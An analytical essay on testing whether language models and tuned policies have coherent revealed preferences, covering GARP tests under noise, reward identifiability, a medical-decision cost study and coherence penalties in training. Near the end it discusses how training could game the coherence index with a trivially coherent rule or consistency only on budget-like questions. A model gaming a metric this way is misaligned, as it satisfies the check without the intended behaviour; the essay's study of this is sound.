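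The test finds the smallest number T that makes the Afriat inequalities solvable when λ_t × T is added to the right-hand side of each one. In the earlier failing example, each rejected bundle cost 2 less than the chosen one, so T is 2. The tester then simulates the noise to see how often it could create a discrepancy that large. If each recorded quantity has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5, it could do so about 21% of the time, so the failure is weak evidence against maximisation. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the figure is about 0.2%. A tester who rejects maximisation only when this figure is below 5% will wrongly reject a true maximiser at most 5% of the time.

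The tester has to know how large the noise is. With a language model, they can estimate it by presenting the same budget repeatedly, but if the estimate is too high, they will dismiss real incoherence as noise.

Allowing several objectives can also make a test too easy to pass. Krishnamurthy describes a test of whether a group of radars is coordinating. The group passes if each purchase can be divided among the members so that every member's share satisfies GARP. If nothing is known about the shares and there are as many members as purchases, any data will pass, because each member can be assigned everything bought on one occasion and nothing on the others. The tester should therefore fix the number of objectives in advance, or check that the objectives predict new choices, as Chawla and colleagues did with their mixtures of rankings.

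Poor search is easiest to detect in a scalar reward model, because the tester can score the missed response directly. When a policy plays a game over several rounds, the last round requires no planning for later moves, so violations that occur only in earlier rounds suggest a planning problem.

Context dependence and mislabelling are harder to tell apart. Options are mislabelled if "three examples" refers to a different text on each menu, whereas a new layout changes only the context in which the same option appears. But someone could defend the model by arguing that an option in a new layout is also a new option. By that reasoning, no option would appear twice and no choices could conflict, so testers need to decide before the test which differences shouldn't matter.

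Violations can have more than one cause, so removing some of them doesn't rule out the other explanations. If a cycle remains after all five checks, the most likely explanation is that the preferences themselves are cyclic.

### What a pass leaves open

When choices satisfy GARP, the Afriat inequalities give a utility function that explains them, but many other functions explain them equally well. Krishnamurthy therefore recommends keeping the whole set of these functions and using it to predict the next choice.

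In the earlier passing example, the chooser took (4, 3) at prices (1, 2) and (3, 4) at prices (2, 1), with a budget of 10 each time. Suppose both goods now cost 1 and the budget is 7.5. Each earlier bundle would cost 7, so the new choice must be strictly better than both. It can't have been affordable on either earlier occasion, so it must contain more than 2.5 units of each good. The two earlier choices narrow the prediction to the middle third of the budget line, but any point in that third is possible.

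The recovered utility is also ordinal, meaning that only the order of its values matters. Suppose one utility function gives three bundles values of 0, 1 and 4, and another gives them 0, 3 and 4. Both rank the bundles identically, so they predict the same choices among them. They differ when the choice is between the middle bundle for certain and a coin toss between the worst and the best. The coin toss has an average utility of 2 under both functions, so a chooser who maximises average utility takes it under the first, where the middle bundle has a value of 1, and refuses it under the second, where the middle bundle has a value of 3. Budget choices without risk can't show which function is right.

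Comparisons can reveal more than the order of rewards, but only under strong assumptions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewards remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. If labellers make errors exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula describes, the error rate reveals the size of each gap in reward. Labels without errors reveal only the order, so noisy labels are more informative than perfect ones if the noise has the assumed form.

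Tasks with several steps add another ambiguity. Suppose an agent goes from a start to a midpoint and then to an end, and the second step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the first's. Adding 9 to the first step's reward and subtracting 10 from the second's leaves the total unchanged, since 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Comparing complete routes therefore can't reveal the change, but comparing single steps can.

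An ambiguity like this is harmless if every candidate reward leads to the same behaviour. This is often true in the environment that produced the data, but it may not be true elsewhere. Suppose a door leads to room 1 or room 2 with equal probability. Rewards of 1 for both rooms give an average of 1, and so do rewards of 11 for room 1 and −9 for room 2, so we can't tell the two apart from the agent's choices of door. In another building, where the same door leads to room 1 with 90% probability, the averages are 1 and 9. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when rewards can depend on where an action leads, a reward inferred from behaviour can imply any average for an action whose outcome probabilities have changed.

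### How a coherent policy can reveal the wrong objective

A tuned policy may pass every test and still give the tester the wrong ranking. Write π_ref(y) for the probability that the starting model produces response y. As noted earlier, the best policy under the KL penalty produces y with a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

Taking logarithms gives

log π(y) = r(y)/β + log π_ref(y) + a constant,

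where the constant is the same for all responses to the prompt. A tester who reads preferences from the policy's likelihoods therefore recovers r/β + log π_ref instead of r. For two responses A and B,

log-odds of A = starting log-odds of A + (r(A) − r(B))/β.

Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B, β is 0.5, and the starting log-odds of A are −3, so that the starting model picks A about 5% of the time. The tuned log-odds are −3 + 1/0.5 = −1, and the policy picks A only 27% of the time. Other values of β give:

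| β | Tuned log-odds of A | How often the policy picks A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 12% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 27% |
| 0.33 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 99.9% |

If r(A) > r(B), ranking the two responses by the policy's likelihood gives the wrong order whenever the starting log-odds of A over B are below −(r(A) − r(B))/β. No coherence test can detect this error, because a ranking by likelihood never contains a cycle, and choices sampled from the policy satisfy the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

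Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and standard reinforcement learning pursue different objectives when this condition holds, which seems too strong. If the comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry formula and there are enough of them, DPO's loss is also lowest when the log-odds are −1, so both methods have the same optimum, a policy that picks A 27% of the time. But they are right that the DPO loss can fall while the policy still favours the worse response, as it does here when the log-odds rise from −3 to −1.

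A tester who has the starting model can undo the distortion by calculating DPO's implicit reward, which gives 0.5 × (−1 − (−3)) = 1, the correct gap. A tester who doesn't know β can still recover the order of the rewards and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. In practice, training doesn't reach the exact optimum, so the recovered reward is approximate.

A similar problem can arise when the tester asks the policy "A or B?". The starting model may favour the first option or a particular letter, and tuning removes that bias only if the reward is strong enough to outweigh it. Running the same questions on the starting model would show how much of the apparent preference was there before tuning.

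### Recovering costs from medical decisions

Choices under uncertainty depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A model that diagnoses an illness on weak evidence may assign the illness a high probability, or may assign a large penalty to missing it. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) try to separate beliefs from preferences by asking the language model for the probability that a patient is ill and, separately, for a choice between diagnosing the illness, ruling it out and deferring the decision.

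If p is the probability of illness, the expected costs are:

- (1 − p) × the cost of a false positive, if the model diagnoses the illness
- p × the cost of a false negative, if it rules the illness out
- a fixed cost, if it defers.

Suppose the loss from a false negative is four times the loss from a false positive. If the model can't defer, it should diagnose the illness whenever p is above 20%. If it can defer, and the loss from deferring is a tenth of the loss from a false positive, it should defer whenever p is between 2.5% and 90%. The researchers infer the losses from the model's decisions, using a random utility model in which a lower expected loss makes a decision more likely. They report only ratios of losses, because the overall scale can't be separated from the amount of noise.

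They tested four language models on heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. They also asked each model what costs it would use, both in general and for specific patients. The table shows how often a model's decision was the best one given its stated probability and each set of costs. In the last column, the prompt for the decision included the model's own probability, and the researchers fitted the costs again:

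| Model | Costs it reported in general | Costs it reported for the case | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to match these decisions, but fitting only two ratios can't easily explain a gap as large as 24% against 82%. The models generally overstated how much worse a false negative was than a false positive, compared with what their decisions implied. For Llama, though, the reported costs for specific patients did almost as well as the fitted ones, so the main problem may be that no set of costs describes its decisions well.

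A model can score high in the third column without making careful trade-offs. In some settings the models deferred almost every time, and a near-zero penalty for deferring explains that behaviour however they weigh false positives against false negatives.

Putting the probability in the prompt also changed the fitted costs. The models deferred less often, as if deferring now had a higher cost. This is context dependence, because the patient and the possible decisions were the same.

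Yamin and colleagues then told the models which costs to use. The fitted ratios usually moved towards the target, but some stopped short, some overshot and some moved the wrong way. The ratios for GPT-5 with high reasoning were the most likely to land near the target, but they still moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings.

The researchers also tried to predict how much the instructions would improve decisions. Predictions that assumed the model would fully adopt the new costs had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used costs fitted to the decisions made after the instruction. The cost formula describes those decisions well, but the fitted result isn't a forecast, because it requires seeing the decisions first. When the researchers instead gave the models accurate probabilities, predictions that assumed unchanged costs had a correlation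 of −0.26 with the actual improvement. A fitted objective can therefore describe behaviour under one prompt and fail to predict it under another.

The results rely on the assumption that the stated probabilities drive the decisions. Adding random errors of about 10% to these probabilities changed the typical cost ratios by at most 2.5%. A systematic gap between the stated probabilities and the ones that drive decisions would matter more. If a model gives a probability of 20% but acts as if it were 50%, a diagnosis that seems to require a cost ratio above 4 requires only a ratio above 1.

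### Estimating preferences and errors together

When a chooser is imperfect, a strange choice may reflect a strange preference or a mistake. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a chooser as a reward plus a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions. It proves that any behaviour is compatible with any reward, given a suitable planner. Someone who always takes tea over coffee may like tea and choose well, may like coffee and always choose the worst option, or may have no preference and take tea by habit.

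More observations don't help, since all three explanations can predict the same behaviour in every situation. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help much either, because reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the description, and "no preference, fixed habit" can be simpler than a realistic account of human biases. The length of a description depends on the programming language it is written in, and some artificial languages would favour the realistic account. Even so, the general conclusion is convincing that the tester has to add an assumption that doesn't come from the choices, such as that the chooser is usually trying to get what it wants.

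Choices that satisfy GARP are consistent with maximising some utility function, and equally consistent with minimising the negative of that function, so a pass does not show which the chooser is doing. Afriat's theorem considers only maximisation.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) builds such assumptions into a statistical model. The preference part of the model has weights for money, inequality and the environment, plus a parameter that divides the money weight between the player's own payoff and a partner's. The error part has five parameters, which measure how heavily the player discounts the future, how often it plans only one step ahead, how closely its choices follow the calculated values, how much it tends to repeat itself, and how often it picks at random.

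The researchers estimated all of these from the choices of three open-weight language models in three games. In the first, contributing tokens lowers the player's own payoff but benefits the pair. In the second, both players risk a loss if they contribute too little. In the third, they draw on a shared resource that can collapse. Each game lasted up to five rounds against a scripted partner, and the prompt disclosed the partner's strategy. The models also completed 15 separate tasks for measuring preferences, such as dividing money between themselves and someone else. Ten of the tasks were already established, and the researchers designed the other five.

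Without instructions about what to value, the models looked generous in these tasks, giving roughly equal weight to their own payoff and the other person's. In every game they looked selfish, putting nearly all of that weight on their own payoff. They also gave the environment less weight than in the tasks. Poor planning can't fully explain the difference, because the models also earned more for themselves in the final round than their choices in the tasks would predict.

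The researchers also gave the models 24 written personas, 23 of which had known target weights. The estimates broadly followed the targets, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in the games. But for a persona that cared only about the environment (target weight 1), the estimate averaged 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.42 in the shared-resource game. The models may have followed the persona less closely in the second game, or the choices there may not separate concern for the environment from self-interest well, because protecting the resource also raises the player's own income.

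Estimating preferences and errors together predicted new choices better than estimating only the errors with preferences fixed at their targets, or estimating only the preferences with choices assumed to be nearly perfect. Estimates from one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming the model played optimally for its persona's targets.

Good prediction doesn't show that the split between preferences and errors is correct, and Abels and colleagues say that their method doesn't establish a unique split. For example, a small contribution could come from indifference to the partner, short-sighted planning or heavy discounting. Their starting assumptions favour precise, far-sighted play, so when the choices fit a selfish preference and a mistake equally well, the estimate will lean towards selfishness.

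With a tuned policy, unlike with a person, a developer may know the reward, the starting model and β, and can then check whether a method recovers the right reward before relying on it elsewhere.

### Training models to be coherent

Andrews proposes using GARP in training as well as in testing. The developer gives the model a fixed role and a batch of budgets, collects its choices, and adds a penalty of 1 − CCEI to the training objective. The two-budget failure with a CCEI of 0.8 would add a penalty of 0.2. The budgets can cover groceries, pensions or the use of time, and a second model can search for new budgets that the first is likely to fail on.

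A similar penalty applies to beliefs. If a model gives a 60% chance each to rain and no rain, a bettor who stakes half a unit against each makes a profit of 0.1 whatever the weather. The penalty is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per unit staked, and it is zero only when the probabilities are consistent. It would be a useful check on the probabilities behind cost estimates like those for medical decisions, although consistent probabilities can still be inaccurate.

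A coherent objective can still be a terrible one. The penalties would not distinguish a model that values what its users value from one that consistently values the opposite, so Andrews intends them to supplement other training signals. The paper presents no training experiment.

Training could also improve the index and little else. If the penalty is strong and the other training signals contain little information about budgets, a model can easily satisfy the penalty by always spending half the budget on each good, even when one is medicine and the other is sweets. Varying the wording wouldn't expose this rule, because it is perfectly coherent. A model could also learn to be consistent on questions that look like budget problems and remain erratic elsewhere. Buchanan and Foster's training experiment somewhat supports this worry, since transitivity fell in one of two cases when they penalised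 other failures.

The CCEI is also an awkward target because a model that fixes every violation except the most serious one doesn't improve its score. A single score for a whole batch of choices gives little guidance about which choice to change.

Aguiar and Kashaev also object to an earlier version of the proposal because the penalty may interfere with the training algorithm in unexpected ways and because the developer has to choose how heavily to weight it. They suggest changing the training data instead of the objective, as they did with the forecasting model Chronos-2. To create each simulated shopper, a program drew random purchases that used the whole budget and kept a purchase only if the shopper's full history still satisfied GARP. By Afriat's theorem, every finished history fits some utility function, so the program never had to specify one.

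The result concerns how well the model predicts people's choices, not whether the model itself has coherent preferences. Training on the simulated shoppers improved its forecasts of the next ten choices for 121 of the 154 people in the three-good panel and worsened them for the other 33. People with a higher CCEI were easier to predict (correlation 0.46), but most of the panel failed GARP and the average forecast still improved.

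It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from GARP. The simulated data also taught the model that shoppers spend their whole budget and that the same spending buys fewer units at a higher price. Aguiar and Kashaev compared the trained model with the original and with random guesses, but not with a version trained on simulated shoppers who spent their whole budget at random. That comparison would show whether coherent purchases are better training data than purchases that only use up the budget.
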